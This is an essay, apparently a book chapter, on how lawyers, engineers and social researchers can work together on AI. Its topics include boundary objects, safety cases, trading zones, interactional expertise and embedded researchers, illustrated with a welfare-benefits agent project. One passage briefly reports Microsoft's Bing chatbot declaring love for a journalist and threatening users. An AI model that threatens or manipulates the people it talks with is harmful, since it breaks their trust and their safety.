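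- Grinnell wanted to show how changes in the environment drive natural selection, which required detailed records of which animals lived where, collected over decades.
- Alexander wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife before farms and towns replaced it. She cared about how the museum kept its specimens but had little interest in Grinnell's theories.
- Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions, supported conservation and wanted a part in professional science.
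- Trappers wanted money. Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to stop them hitting animals on the head, which broke the skulls.
- University administrators wanted funding and prestige.

Grinnell gave collectors precise instructions for preserving and labelling animals, without trying to interest everyone in evolution. One zoologist told Star and Griesemer that without a label "a specimen is just dead meat". Grinnell also gave collectors a standard notebook format for recording the habitat and time of capture. They had to note the altitude and county too, and to write full notes even when the information seemed useless, because nobody could predict what later researchers would need.

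Grinnell and his colleagues used collectors' notes to list the species found in an area and map each one's range. They then compared these ranges with maps of environmental factors such as temperature and rainfall. If a species disappeared where the rainfall changed, rainfall might be what limited it. Collectors who recorded where they found a species contributed to this argument without having to know anything about it.

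Star and Griesemer think the instructions worked because they explained how to collect specimens but not why. People who disagreed about evolution, or had never thought about it, could still label a mouse the same way. Grinnell also had to keep the instructions short enough not to spoil the camping trip but complete enough to make the specimens useful to biologists.

Star and Griesemer conclude that people can cooperate without first reaching consensus. The objects that groups share must be flexible enough to meet each group's needs and robust enough to keep a common identity. These objects are loosely structured when the groups use them together and more tightly structured when a single group works with them.

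This is one case study, and Star and Griesemer call their discussion suggestive rather than conclusive. The university's archives hold far more material about Grinnell and Alexander than about the trappers, so the study can't show how well the arrangement suited everyone. Alexander's money may also explain part of the cooperation.

### Four types of boundary object

Star and Griesemer found four types at the museum, and the welfare project could use all of them.

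| Type | What it is | At the museum | In the welfare project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | An indexed collection from which each group takes what it needs | The specimens and their records | An archive of invented claims, refusal letters and logs of what the agent did |
| Ideal type | A simplified description that fits no single case exactly but gives everyone something to refer to | The concept of a species | A diagram of a claim's route from application to tribunal |
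| Coincident boundaries | Something with the same outline for every group but different contents | Maps of California, on which collectors marked trails and campsites and biologists marked ecological zones | A set of 600 refused claims, which the engineer sorts by the cause of the error and the lawyer by the legal ground |
| Standardised form | A fixed set of questions that people in different places answer in the same way | The form that collectors filled in for each animal | A one-page record of each contested decision |

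The types solve different problems. A repository suits pooled tasks because the lawyer can take out letters and the engineer can take out logs without discussing why they want them. An ideal type helps people talk but leaves out local detail. If the diagram shows only written appeals, for example, the team may forget the claimants who phone.

### Where the concept stops being useful

Many researchers have adopted the idea of boundary objects, perhaps too loosely. Huvila, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *Boundary Objects in Information Science*, counted more than 6,300 citations of the 1989 article on Google Scholar by April 2016. They list studies that treat musical scores, metaphors, water, gender and cancer as boundary objects. If almost anything qualifies, the concept can't help a team decide which documents or tools to make.

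In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), Star objected that researchers had focused on how groups can interpret an object differently and had neglected how people move between its loose shared version and the detailed versions they use in their own work. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, an online summary of her article, adds that boundary objects arise when groups with different interests have a common need for information to get some work done. An object that groups interpret differently but don't use in joint work doesn't meet that description.

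As Huvila and colleagues summarise Star's article, an object also can't do this job if the groups are too large and varied, or too small and similar. A form meant for everyone who has a view on AI would have to be so general that nobody could use it, while two computer scientists who share an office don't need a form because they can talk.

Star also described how standards become inadequate. Some cases don't fit a standard's categories and end up under "none of the above". When enough of these cases accumulate, people make new objects to handle them.

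Huvila and colleagues also cite a distinction between objects that people actually use across groups and objects that managers have declared to be bridges. Star and Griesemer noted that the museum's boundary objects emerged as people worked together and that no single person engineered them, although Grinnell did design the collecting methods. A team should therefore expect to revise the first version of a form once people have used it.

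### What different boundaries demand of a document

A form that works between two groups may fail between two others, because the groups may differ in more than vocabulary. Paul Carlile, a management scholar, studied four departments that depended on one another to make a mass-produced product, as he describes in *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries*. Carlile (2004), in *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming*, sets out a scheme of three boundaries between specialists:

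- At a syntactic boundary, both sides already know how their work depends on the other's and only need a common language to transfer facts. A price or a technical specification is enough. The document has to represent the facts so that both can read them.
- At a semantic boundary, something new has come up and the old words no longer mean the same thing to both sides. The document also has to help each side learn what the other means.
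- At a pragmatic boundary, the two sides' interests conflict as well. Someone has to change how they work, so both sides must be able to alter the document as they negotiate.

The demands accumulate, so people at a pragmatic boundary still need common words and meanings. According to Huvila and colleagues, Carlile matched repositories to syntactic boundaries, standardised forms and methods to semantic ones, and objects, models and maps to pragmatic ones.

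The welfare project has all three kinds of problem. The date of a refusal is a syntactic problem, which the team can settle by agreeing on a format. "Reason" is a semantic problem, because the lawyer means the ground on which the agency must defend its decision and the engineer means whatever caused the agent's output. Whether letters must list every ground for refusal is a pragmatic problem, because meeting that requirement could take the engineer months. A draft letter that both can edit would help them more than a memo from the lawyer.

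Carlile (2004) thinks organisations get into trouble when they treat a conflict of interests as a matter of passing on information. *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* illustrates this with the passenger jet engine market, where General Electric overtook Pratt and Whitney after it began selling engines at cost and earning its profit from servicing. Ease of repair then mattered much more, so General Electric gave maintenance workers a way to influence the design engineers. Pratt and Whitney bought service companies but didn't redesign its engines or reorganise its work, and it lost money on most of the servicing it did on its own engines.

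This case study covers two companies and was written after the winner was clear, and the low prices may explain much of General Electric's success. But an AI company could make the same mistake by asking an ethics team to comment on a model without giving anyone a reason, or the power, to change it.

### A test for boundary objects

These ideas suggest three conditions that separate a boundary object from a vague slogan:

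1. Each group does specific work with it. Both sides can name a task that would stop if the object disappeared.
2. The common form stays fixed. Every group's copy has the same boxes, or the same definition, whatever each group adds for its own use.
3. Each group knows that the other reads it differently. Neither has to master the other's reading, but both can say roughly what it is.

Star and Griesemer didn't require each group to know how the others interpreted a shared object. A trapper could sell a skin to the museum without knowing ecology, because Grinnell understood both uses and had written the instructions to suit them. Knowing each other's interpretations matters more when the groups have to revise the object together, because they can't negotiate over a difference they haven't noticed.

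The test is a rule of thumb based on one case study and some theoretical work. It can help a team find weaknesses in a document, but a document that passes may still not improve anyone's research.

### Four candidates from AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long relied on such arguments, and some AI researchers want developers to write them too. In the welfare project, the main claim might be that the agent is safe enough to refuse benefits without a caseworker's approval. That claim would rest on narrower ones, each needing its own evidence, for instance that the agent rarely refuses eligible people and that those it does refuse can get the decision reversed.

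Each side can use such a document for its own work while the structure of claims and evidence stays the same. The engineers supply test results, the lawyer checks whether the claims cover what the law requires, and the agency decides whether to allow the system. The most likely weakness is that the sides read "rarely" differently. The engineer may take it to mean that fewer than 1% of the agent's refusals are wrong. If the agency refuses 50,000 claims a year, that could still be almost 500 people, and to the lawyer each of them has a right to a remedy. The team needs to write both readings into the case.

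A safety case also crosses a pragmatic boundary, because the developer usually writes the argument and benefits if others accept it. The lawyer isn't doing specific work with the safety case if she can only comment on a finished 80-page file, but she would be if she could add a claim that the developer then had to support.

The phrase "AI safety" does worse because it names a research community and a goal, which people can support without doing anything together. It also has no fixed common form, so researchers counting safety papers had to decide for themselves which ones belonged. People do know that others read the phrase differently, since they often argue about it.

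Nobody uses "AI safety" the way museum workers and biologists used "species," one of Star and Griesemer's ideal types. "Species" is also vague, because it describes no particular animal. But museum workers used it to label and file each specimen, and biologists used the same labels to draw their maps. The phrase "AI safety" may still help bring people to the same conference, where they could make something more useful, such as a shared list of incidents in which an agent exceeded its authority.

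AI LEGO is a closer fit, because Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed it as a boundary object. They first interviewed four AI developers, two product managers and two designers, and found that developers rarely handed over their design choices in a form that other roles could use. With general tools such as shared documents and task trackers, people often needed a lot of extra effort to reach a shared understanding.

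In one web tool, developers describe a planned system in blocks, one for each stage of development. Designers and managers go through a checklist for each block and mark choices that could cause harm. A language model also generates personas, descriptions of imaginary people the system might affect, to suggest problems the team has missed. For example, if developers write in a block that a hiring tool will learn from ten years of past hires, a designer can object before anyone trains the model.

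Wu and colleagues tested AI LEGO with 18 practitioners in six mixed teams and compared it with a Google document and worksheets from an existing method for predicting harms. With AI LEGO, participants identified 195% more problematic design choices on average, and the harms they found had a median likelihood rating 1.25 points higher on a four-point scale.

The tool gives each role specific work and keeps the blocks the same for everyone. Whether the two sides understand each other's interpretations depends on what they do after the handover. A developer might read a comment as a bug to fix when the designer meant it as a reason to drop the feature.

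The tool's makers ran the study, with only six teams. The main result compares the whole tool with the baseline, so it doesn't separate the effect of the shared blocks from that of the checklists or the language model's suggestions. Finding more harms is useful only if somebody then changes the design, and a short exercise can't show whether a company would.

The last candidate is a tool for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a system under a regulator's supervision before putting it on the market. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one for AI. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026) describes the tool, which is for the people who meet in a sandbox. Companies know their systems but often not the law, regulators know the law but may have no experience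 of testing AI, and technical experts run the tests.

The tool contains a catalogue of tests and datasets. Users link a legal requirement to something they can measure, pick suitable tests, run them from a shared dashboard and produce a report. Interpreting the result together is the difficult part. Landa-Oregi and colleagues point out that 99% accuracy at detecting objects may be enough for a security camera but isn't for a car that has to detect pedestrians.

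They call the tool a boundary negotiating artefact, meaning something that helps people work out what a shared object means before its meaning has settled. In their account, the boundary objects are the AI system and the regulation, which every party already has to deal with. The tests and measures change with each system, so only the tool's general steps stay fixed. Fixing only the steps makes sense early on, when nobody yet knows which measure fits which legal requirement.

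Landa-Oregi and colleagues developed the tool over three rounds of design but left qualitative evaluation for future work. For now, the welfare team could borrow the idea of linking each legal duty to a test, without assuming the tool helps people understand each other.

### Words that only seem to have a shared meaning

Some words cause more trouble than slogans because people rely on them in their work. In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue that this is true of the psychological terms in rules for AI agents, such as "learning", "memory", "values" and "trust". They call these terms counterfeit boundary objects because each group believes that the other reads them as it does, whereas groups that share a real boundary object know that they read it differently. They distinguish this from a trading zone, where groups cooperate through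 a limited common language, because in a trading zone each group has developed its own meaning for the shared word.

"Learning" is their clearest example. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it is reasonable to say a model learns during training. After release the weights are usually fixed, but an official who hears that an agent "learns from its interactions" may still expect it to improve with experience, as a new caseworker would. Similarly, ten years of good decisions can show something about a caseworker's character, while an agent's good record shows only how it behaves in conditions like those it has already met.

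The argument fits the test, partly because the third condition draws on it. Officials and engineers each use "learning" for a specific purpose, but neither side knows that the other uses it differently. How often people in mixed teams misunderstand each other in this way is still uncertain. Lasser-Chere and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual, not empirical. Their opening example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for a journalist and threatened users in 2023. Microsoft wrote that long conversations could confuse the model, and then limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues concede they can't show that different wording would have led to different decisions, and that the limit was also a defensible technical fix.

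A small experiment could check the claim. Researchers could show officials and engineers the sentence "The agent learns from successful appeals" and ask two questions:

- If a claimant wins an appeal on Monday, will the agent decide an identical claim correctly on Tuesday?
- How would someone from the other profession answer?

Suppose officials and engineers are asked a yes-or-no question about what a word means. Nine out of ten officials say yes, only two out of ten engineers do, and most officials expect the engineers to agree with them. Most officials would then wrongly believe that both groups mean the same thing by the word. If they correctly predicted the engineers' answer, the difference in usage would do much less harm.

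The right answer also depends on the system, because some agents store notes between sessions and developers may retrain a model on past appeals. An agent that got Monday's case wrong might then get Tuesday's right. Lasser-Chere and colleagues accept that agents can change in these ways, but don't count this as development in the human sense. The welfare team cares more about whether Tuesday's claimant gets the right decision than about whether the agent's change counts as "learning".

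Lasser-Chere and colleagues list 37 terms with replacements and give six questions for checking a policy document. They warn that changing only the words would repeat the old errors. A team of six can often manage without replacements, because one conversation about Monday and Tuesday is enough to reveal the difference. But a published policy reaches people who were not part of that conversation, so it is safer to replace "the agent learns from appeals" with "staff retrain the agent on appeal outcomes every six months", if that is what happens.

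### A form for contested decisions

The lawyer and the engineer on the welfare team pass each case in the contestability test back and forth, so they need a boundary object, meaning a shared document that each can use. This could be a one-page form with eight boxes, filled in for each contested refusal in the simulated office.

| Box | Who fills it in | What the engineer does with it | What the lawyer does with it |
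|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Case number, date, and who decided (caseworker, agent, or agent with a caseworker's approval) | Engineer | Finds the log of the decision | Checks the deadline for an appeal |
| 2. Reason for refusal, copied word for word from the letter | Engineer | Treats it as a hypothesis to test | Checks whether it meets the duty to give reasons |
| 3. What the claimant did next, in the claimant's own words | Lawyer | Adds that kind of request to the simulated office | Decides whether it counts as a request for review |
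| 4. The disputed fact and the evidence | Lawyer | Knows which fact to change before the rerun | Judges whether the evidence is strong enough |
| 5. The agent's answer after the engineer corrects that fact | Engineer | Learns whether the stated reason caused the refusal | Learns whether the claimant could have won by disproving it |
| 6. The correct decision, and the rule behind it | Lawyer | Scores the agent's decision | Compares it with what the claimant received |
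| 7. What the office finally did: reversed the refusal, upheld it, received a new claim, heard nothing more, or other | Engineer | Counts reversals | Checks whether the claimant got a remedy |
| 8. Where our readings differ | Both | Looks for a test that would settle it | Looks for a rule that would settle it |

Suppose the claimant in case 212 receives a letter refusing her claim because she didn't send proof of rent by 14 March. She phones to say she posted it on 9 March and has a receipt. The lawyer writes this in boxes 3 and 4. The engineer marks the document as received on time and runs the agent again, but it still refuses the claim. He writes that in box 5, searches the log and finds that the agent had confused her with a former tenant at the same address. The engineer sees the case as an error in matching records, while the lawyer sees it as a letter that sent the claimant off to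 disprove something that had no effect on the decision.

Boxes 5 and 7 are separate because the engineer and the lawyer may define a reversal differently. If the agent grants the claim on the rerun, the engineer may call that a reversal, but to the lawyer nothing has changed until the office issues a new decision. With a single box for "reversed", they could fill in hundreds of forms before noticing the difference.

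The form's length is a practical problem because each side wants more detail from the other. If a form takes 20 minutes and the team has 600 cases, the work takes 200 hours. Suppose the lawyer wants a full account of every phone call, which adds 10 minutes per form, or 100 hours. The engineer could offer her a separate sheet for 60 randomly chosen cases, which would take only 10 hours. The form itself would stay the same for every case, and each side could attach whatever else it needs, such as the agent's logs or notes on case law.

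Before using the form, the lawyer and the engineer could each fill in all eight boxes for the same five cases and compare their answers. For box 3, each could also write down what they expect the other to do with the entry. If the engineer expects the lawyer to treat a phone call as a complaint but she treats it as a request for review, they can record the difference in box 8. The sociologist should read the drafts too, because the boxes determine which parts of a claimant's experience the study can count.

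The team will also need to look at the answers marked "other". If 90 of the first 300 forms have "other" in box 7, and 70 of those describe claimants who went to a local politician for help, the team should add a category for that. Someone then has to sort the first 300 cases again, or the team can't compare them with later ones. One person should keep the master copy and number each version. In a project shared by several institutions, a body that answers to both sides could do this.

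## Placing translators and social researchers inside technical groups

The lawyer and the engineer can exchange facts through a shared form, but someone on the team has to understand the other discipline's work well enough to discuss it and know what to ask next. The team can assign a member to translate between the two disciplines. It can also place a researcher from one discipline in another's working group for weeks or years, which researchers call embedding.

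### Cooperating without agreeing

Groups can do a lot together before they understand each other well. The historian of physics Peter Galison uses the term "trading zone" for a setting where groups with different concepts cooperate through a limited common language. *Trading with the Enemy* (Galison, 2010) describes the puzzle that led him to the idea. He had come to see physics as three subcultures (theorists, experimenters and instrument makers), each with its own standards of proof. The more convincingly he showed that they were independent, the harder it became to explain how they worked together.

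Galison drew on the work of linguists who study border regions, where people trade without a common language. These people often develop a pidgin, a reduced language that borrows from both sides, and some pidgins grow into full languages. Police Motu, from what is now Papua New Guinea, eventually became rich enough for radio programmes. Galison began to ask the same questions about science. For instance, he wanted to know what theoretical physicists left out when they talked to the radio engineers they built radar with in the Second World War.

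Trade requires very little agreement. In Galison's example, one person swaps a salt shaker for a statuette. The statuette may be a religious object to one of them and a decoration to the other. They only have to agree that the objects are worth exchanging.

Galison's best scientific example is a rule for setting clocks. Station A sends a signal to station B at noon. If a signal takes two millionths of a second to make the round trip, B sets its clock to noon plus one millionth of a second when the signal arrives. Around 1900 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré used this rule in physics, in philosophical writing about time, and in his work with the people who measured longitude for maps. Galison argues that none of these uses is the real one from which the others derive.

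In the welfare project, "rerun the claim with one fact corrected" could be a rule of this kind. The engineer sees a rerun as a test of what caused the agent's decision, and the lawyer sees it as evidence about whether an appeal could have succeeded. Both know what to do when someone asks for one. After a few months the team might have 20 such phrases, which would sound odd to anyone else but let the six of them work quickly.

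This explains how cooperation is possible, but not which teams will manage it. A phrase that lets specialists exchange work may not tell them enough to check it. If the lawyer knows only that a rerun "failed", she can't ask whether the engineer corrected the record the agent actually used. To ask that, she would need to know more about his work, though not enough to do it herself.

### Learning to talk about work you can't do

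Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, use the term interactional expertise for enough command of a field's language to discuss its work well without being able to do it. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace the idea to what they now call the separation principle. On this principle, a community needs both its practices and its language to develop its way of understanding the world, but one person can acquire that understanding through the language alone, by spending long enough among people who use it. Sports coaches who never played the sport, managers of technical projects and reviewers of grant applications all rely on interactional expertise.

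Collins's own fieldwork is their most detailed example. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and in 2000 he argued heatedly with Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, the large US detector project. Collins repeated a disaffected LIGO scientist's view that the team should study noise further before building machines costing $100 million. Barish replied that a prototype with 40-metre arms could already measure movements of about 10<sup>−19</sup> metres. The full instrument had to reach 10<sup>−21</sup>, and he said that making its arms 100 times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity.

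Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the instrument. Barish said it hadn't, and that the big machine would need it. Collins then asked whether changing the configuration could introduce new sources of noise. Barish said "Of course," though he considered such noise a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental obstacle.

Collins hadn't done any new physics, and the doubts came from someone else, but he knew which question the argument left open and could follow the answer. When he wrote up the exchange, he stopped before his own question and invited readers to work out what he should say next. He expected most to fail, even though they had understood every step so far. A clear explanation makes people feel that they know a subject until they have to continue the argument themselves. An engineer who has read the lawyer's two-page summary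 of welfare law is in the same position, and he may not find out until a claim arrives that the summary doesn't cover.

Collins and Evans also suspect that interactional expertise decays without regular contact with people who do the work. A sociologist who learned in 2024 how engineers test AI agents, and hasn't talked to an engineer since, would be using outdated language.

Researchers haven't settled how much of a field someone can learn through talk alone. Collins and Evans proposed, as a bold conjecture, that a person who learns only by talking with practitioners can in principle become indistinguishable from them in any test that uses only language. They didn't really believe this, so they ran tests with blind people to find where it failed, and were surprised when they found no such point. They now think the claim needs modifying for some conditions that affect early brain development.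 The claim is also hard to test properly, because researchers have to show that anyone who fails had a full chance to learn and that anyone who passes learned only by talking.

Even a very good command of a field's language doesn't bring authority. Collins thought his expertise did not justify making technical contributions to gravitational wave physics, however much he understood, because he belonged to a different community from Barish. This can be a serious problem in a mixed AI team, where a sociologist might understand the design of a test as well as the people who built it and still find that nobody feels obliged to act on her objection. The welfare team's charter deals with this by requiring support from both kinds of researcher before anyone changes the definition of a contestable decision.

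### The imitation game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. A judge with the expertise sends written questions to two hidden people, one who also has it and one who is pretending, then guesses which is which. If judges do no better than chance, the pretender passes.

Collins passed as a gravitational wave physicist after nearly a decade of immersion, but the test needed careful rules. The organisers banned mathematical questions, and the judges didn't ask personal ones, such as who had supervised a respondent's doctorate. Someone also edited the answers to remove clues in their style.

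The welfare team could try the game with the computer scientist who has worked most closely with the lawyer. Welfare lawyers from outside the project would question him and a real lawyer, and make 20 guesses in all about which one is the lawyer. Guessing blindly, they would get about ten right. They would get 15 or more right by luck only about one time in 50, so that result would show that he can't pass. Eleven right answers would show much less, because judges who could spot him 60% of the time would still get 11 or fewer right in about 40% of such trials.

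A project doesn't need to go that far. Collins and Evans say that critics misread them as requiring people to pass the game. They point out that most of their experiments compare the pass rates of whole groups, and that few people could match Collins's years in the field. They suggest a thought experiment instead, in which someone who claims the expertise asks whether they could pass if the questions covered only the substance of the field. The answer will usually be no, and the person should then ask which questions they couldn't answer and whether those gaps matter.

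This is a good exercise for a mixed team because it takes only an hour. The computer scientist might find that he can answer questions about deadlines and evidence, but not about when a tribunal will accept a late appeal. If the simulated office includes late appeals, he needs to learn that. He may also know nothing about lawyers' fees, but he doesn't need to learn about them.

Language models have made the written version of the game less useful for checking people. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model has passed a three-party Turing test in Finland, but that passing in one domain is not conclusive. A candidate who types answers from another room could let a model write them, so a face-to-face conversation would be safer.

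### The translator's job

A translator is someone whose recognised job is to make each side's questions, methods and results usable by the other. Researchers who study interdisciplinary work often use the broader term integration expert. The Aeschiried Integrators use it in *Towards a theory of change to institutionalise integration experts and expertise* for specialists who lead, manage, assess or advise on the combining of different kinds of knowledge.

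Suppose the computer scientists report that the reason in the agent's letter was the real cause of the refusal in 71% of cases. The figure alone means little to the lawyer, so the translator explains that 29 of every 100 letters would lead a claimant to collect evidence against the wrong reason. The lawyer then asks whether some of those 29 claimants were refused on two grounds, either of which would have been enough. The translator turns her question into a test the computer scientists can run, in which they correct the stated fact and the hidden one separately, then both together, and count how often the decision changes each time.

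Integration experts need more than a knowledge of two vocabularies. At a workshop during a 2019 conference in Gothenburg, 47 people discussed what these experts do, including bringing people together, translating, running meetings, handling conflict and judging how well the process is going. The organisers stressed that such experts also contribute their own ideas. Few people can do all of this, so the organisers thought a small team might share the work.

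Participants disagreed less about the qualities a translator needs. Several thought interactional expertise was particularly important. One argued that a translator should also have done real research in some field, not necessarily one of the project's, to know how it feels to contribute to a debate. Another had found it hard to keep the right distance from a topic, because a translator who knows nothing about it can't help and one who knows it too well already has an answer in mind.

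The argument for making this work a career is that people who do it without one fare badly. Workshop participants said that they didn't fit the categories universities use. The organisers added, partly from their own experience, that others often mistake integration experts for mere coordinators or administrators. One participant described the path as "academic suicide". Another said that their university trained such people on the job and then lost the good ones because it had no permanent posts to offer. If translators' skills take years to acquire and projects last three or four years, a university that lets translators go after each project has to train new ones every time. The organisers called on funders to require applicants to plan for integration and to pay for people to do it. The Aeschiried Integrators returned to the question in February 2023, at a pilot workshop in Switzerland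 on how institutions could recognise the work.

The organisers also saw risks in their own proposal. Translators may exhaust themselves trying to meet the standards of a discipline as well as those of their actual job. If they form a profession with its own departments and journals, they may lose the daily contact with other fields that makes them useful. The rest of the team may stop trying to understand one another once that is someone else's job.

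The case for this is plausible and comes from people who know the job well, but the evidence is weak. The people at the workshop had chosen to come, many did this kind of work, and some would benefit from new posts. Nobody compared projects that had a translator with similar projects that didn't.

Part-time translators are enough for a team of six. The welfare project could ask the lawyer and one of the computer scientists to each spend half a day a week translating, which over four years comes to 9.6 of the project's 288 person-months, or about 3%. Two people are safer than one, since most contact between AI safety and AI ethics already depends on a few well-connected authors. The charter should name both people and list the work among their duties, so that neither has to do it unrecognized in their own time.

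### Asking questions inside the laboratory

Translators can do much of their work in meetings, but many of the choices that shape a study are never discussed there. Embedding social researchers in the technical group puts them where people make those choices.

Erik Fisher, a humanities scholar, developed a method for this while he was embedded in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. He met the engineers regularly and talked through whatever they were deciding at the time, using a protocol with four parts. He later directed the Socio-Technical Integration Research project, which used the protocol in other laboratories. With the welfare project's sociologist sitting beside the engineer, a session could go like this:

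1. *Opportunity.* The sociologist asks what the engineer has to decide. He needs 600 appeal letters from invented claimants by Friday.
2. *Considerations.* She asks what matters to the choice. He mentions speed, and wants the letters to be consistent. She says that real claimants often leave out the date, describe two problems at once or answer a question nobody asked.
3. *Alternatives.* They look for other ways to do it. A language model could write all 600 letters. It could imitate 40 anonymised real letters that the sociologist has collected. Or it could write 500 letters the easy way and 100 in the style of the real ones.
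4. *Outcomes.* They work out what each option would lead to. Letting the model write everything would take an hour but might make the agent look better than it is. Imitating real letters throughout would take a week, because she would have to check them all. The mixture would take a day and show whether the style of a letter affects the result.

The engineer chooses the mixture of tidy and untidy letters. Suppose the agent reverses 45% of its wrong refusals when the letters are tidy and 25% when they aren't. If the project had used only tidy letters, it would have reported 45%, and an agency might have relied on that figure.

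The sociologist asked about a choice while it was still open and changing it would take a day. She didn't make the decision or accuse anyone of doing anything wrong. If a reviewer had noticed the same problem in the finished paper, fixing it would have required a new experiment. The method also depends on repetition. After ten such conversations, the engineer might start to consider, without being asked, how real claimants write, which is the kind of change Fisher hoped for.

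The Socio-Technical Integration Research project placed doctoral students from the social sciences and humanities in about 20 laboratories in several countries, for roughly 12 weeks each. The students reported that scientists became more aware of choices they had been making out of habit, and that some changed their procedures or the direction of their experiments. The students' conversations with the scientists generally didn't disrupt the research.

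These are case studies, but their shared protocol makes them more useful than unrelated stories. Their main weakness is that the embedded students reported the changes themselves, in laboratories that had agreed to host them. A group that hosts a philosopher for three months is probably more open to outside questions than one that refuses. The studies also did not include similar laboratories without a visitor, so we don't know how often scientists would have changed their procedures anyway.

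### Two placements that went badly

SynBERC, a synthetic biology research centre based at the University of California, Berkeley, gave social researchers a much more ambitious role. When it opened in 2006 with money from the National Science Foundation, one of its main research strands was "human practices", which the anthropologist Paul Rabinow came to lead, working with Gaymon Bennett. Rabinow and Bennett wanted to help decide what problems the centre should work on and how its members should conduct themselves, rather than comment on the consequences after the biologists had finished.

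By Rabinow and Bennett's account, the biologists were mostly indifferent. The centre and its funder wanted practical guidance on safety and security, which Rabinow and Bennett thought reduced their role to a service. Within about five years Rabinow no longer led the social research strand. People at the centre would tell the story differently, and some thought the strand hadn't given them what they needed. In both versions, the two sides never agreed on what the social researchers were there to produce.

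Ana Viseu spent three years as the in-house social scientist at a nanotechnology facility at Cornell University, part of a national network that had promised its funder it would attend to social and ethical issues. She later described being expected to observe without disturbing anything. She could voice concerns but was not supposed to act on them. The facility could cite her presence as a sign that it took these issues seriously, whether or not anyone's research changed.

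| | Fisher's project | Human practices at SynBERC | Viseu at Cornell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Could only ask questions, but about decisions people were making that week | A formal strand of the centre, with little influence on the biologists' work | Expected to observe, with little say in the research |
| Timing | While choices were still open | At the founding, before the sides had agreed on the task | After the facility was already running |
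| Money | A separate research grant | The centre's own grant | Her employer's budget |
| Who judged the work | Mainly supervisors in the visitor's own field | The centre's leaders and funder | Mainly the host organisation |

Formal rank made less difference than one might expect. The doctoral students reported changes despite having no power, while Rabinow, who had a place in the centre's structure, reported indifference. One explanation is that a small question about this week's catalyst or letters is easy to act on, whereas a proposal to rethink how a whole centre works threatens the people who were there first.

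Funding and evaluation probably mattered too. A student with a separate grant and a supervisor elsewhere can ask awkward questions without losing their job. If the host both pays the embedded person and judges their work, the host's idea of a useful contribution tends to win. This can happen without bad faith, because a centre director who has to satisfy a funder will naturally prefer a safety checklist to an essay on how scientists ought to live.

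Three cases can't separate these explanations, however. Fisher's students were trying to achieve much less, since a changed procedure in one laboratory counts as success for them but would have counted as failure for Rabinow and Bennett. A 12-week visit is also too short for the host to tire of the visitor. In all three cases, the main accounts come from the embedded researchers, who had reasons to emphasise their influence or their frustration.

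For the welfare project, the cases suggest a modest placement with a definite job. The sociologist could work in the engineers' office for the first 12 weeks of the contestability test, when the engineers make most of the choices about what the simulation can record. Her salary would come from a line in the joint grant that the engineers don't control, and her own department would assess her. Each week she would go through one open decision with the engineers and write down what they considered, what they chose and why. The rule that nobody can finalise a choice until the others have had two days to object would give her questions some force.

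Engineers should also join social researchers in the field. If the engineer spends a week with the sociologist in a benefits office, he'll see claimants arrive with carrier bags full of paper, and will probably build the next version of the simulation differently.

### A fellowship that brings other fields to AI safety

PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems and now called PrincInt (Principles of Intelligence), brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. Its summer fellowship, first run in 2022, pairs people who have graduate-level research experience with mentors who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The organisers have published unusually frank accounts of how the programme went.

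The 2022 fellowship had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. Before the programme began, fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk. They then worked on a project for 12 weeks, with a stipend of $3,000 a month, two retreats and regular check-ins. The organisers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 had made interesting progress, and that the fellowship had made a real difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey said the fellowship had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. The fellowship led to three to five long-term collaborations.

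Few fellows were social researchers. By the organisers' approximate count, the 20 included two economists and one computational social scientist, or 15%. Five more came from formal philosophy or the philosophy of science. Counting them would raise the share to 40%, but most people with that training don't study how AI affects people and institutions. The rest came mainly from physics, neuroscience and biology.

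The organisers said they had done well at attracting philosophers, physicists and brain scientists but had "underperformed" with legal and political theory, institutional economics and similar fields, which they called a missed opportunity. They also said that fellows produced less finished work than their progress deserved, and that those who wanted to connect their field to current machine-learning methods needed more technical knowledge than the programme had taught them. The second problem is to be expected if learning a field's language takes years.

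The organisers also thought that academic incentives had held fellows back, because they sometimes aimed for papers when a forum post would have spread their ideas faster. They therefore planned to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting incentives. That makes sense for a three-month programme meant to produce quick results. But a political theorist who needs journal articles to keep her job has those incentives, so screening for them may reduce this problem while making the other one worse.

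The 2023 fellowship had 18 fellows and 11 mentors (Nora and Dusan 2024, *Retrospective*). The main changes were a six-week residency in Prague, three progress reports from each fellow and a final symposium that about 170 people attended. Fellows had on average about three more years of research experience than the first group, and the organisers were happier with their work. But most projects dealt with natural systems, such as brains and ant colonies, rather than social ones. The organisers said they still believed there were lessons to learn from social systems, though they had found more success with researchers in neuroscience and evolutionary theory.

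The list of projects supports that. Two of the 18 were mainly about law or governance, and one of those was among the fellowship's biggest successes. Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law who has since joined PIBBSS's board, worked out how courts could use liability, including punitive damages, to make AI developers bear the cost of risks too large to insure. His project shows that a legal scholar can move into AI risk and produce something quickly. But judging by its description, the project didn't integrate disciplines, since no technical researcher had to change an experiment because of it.

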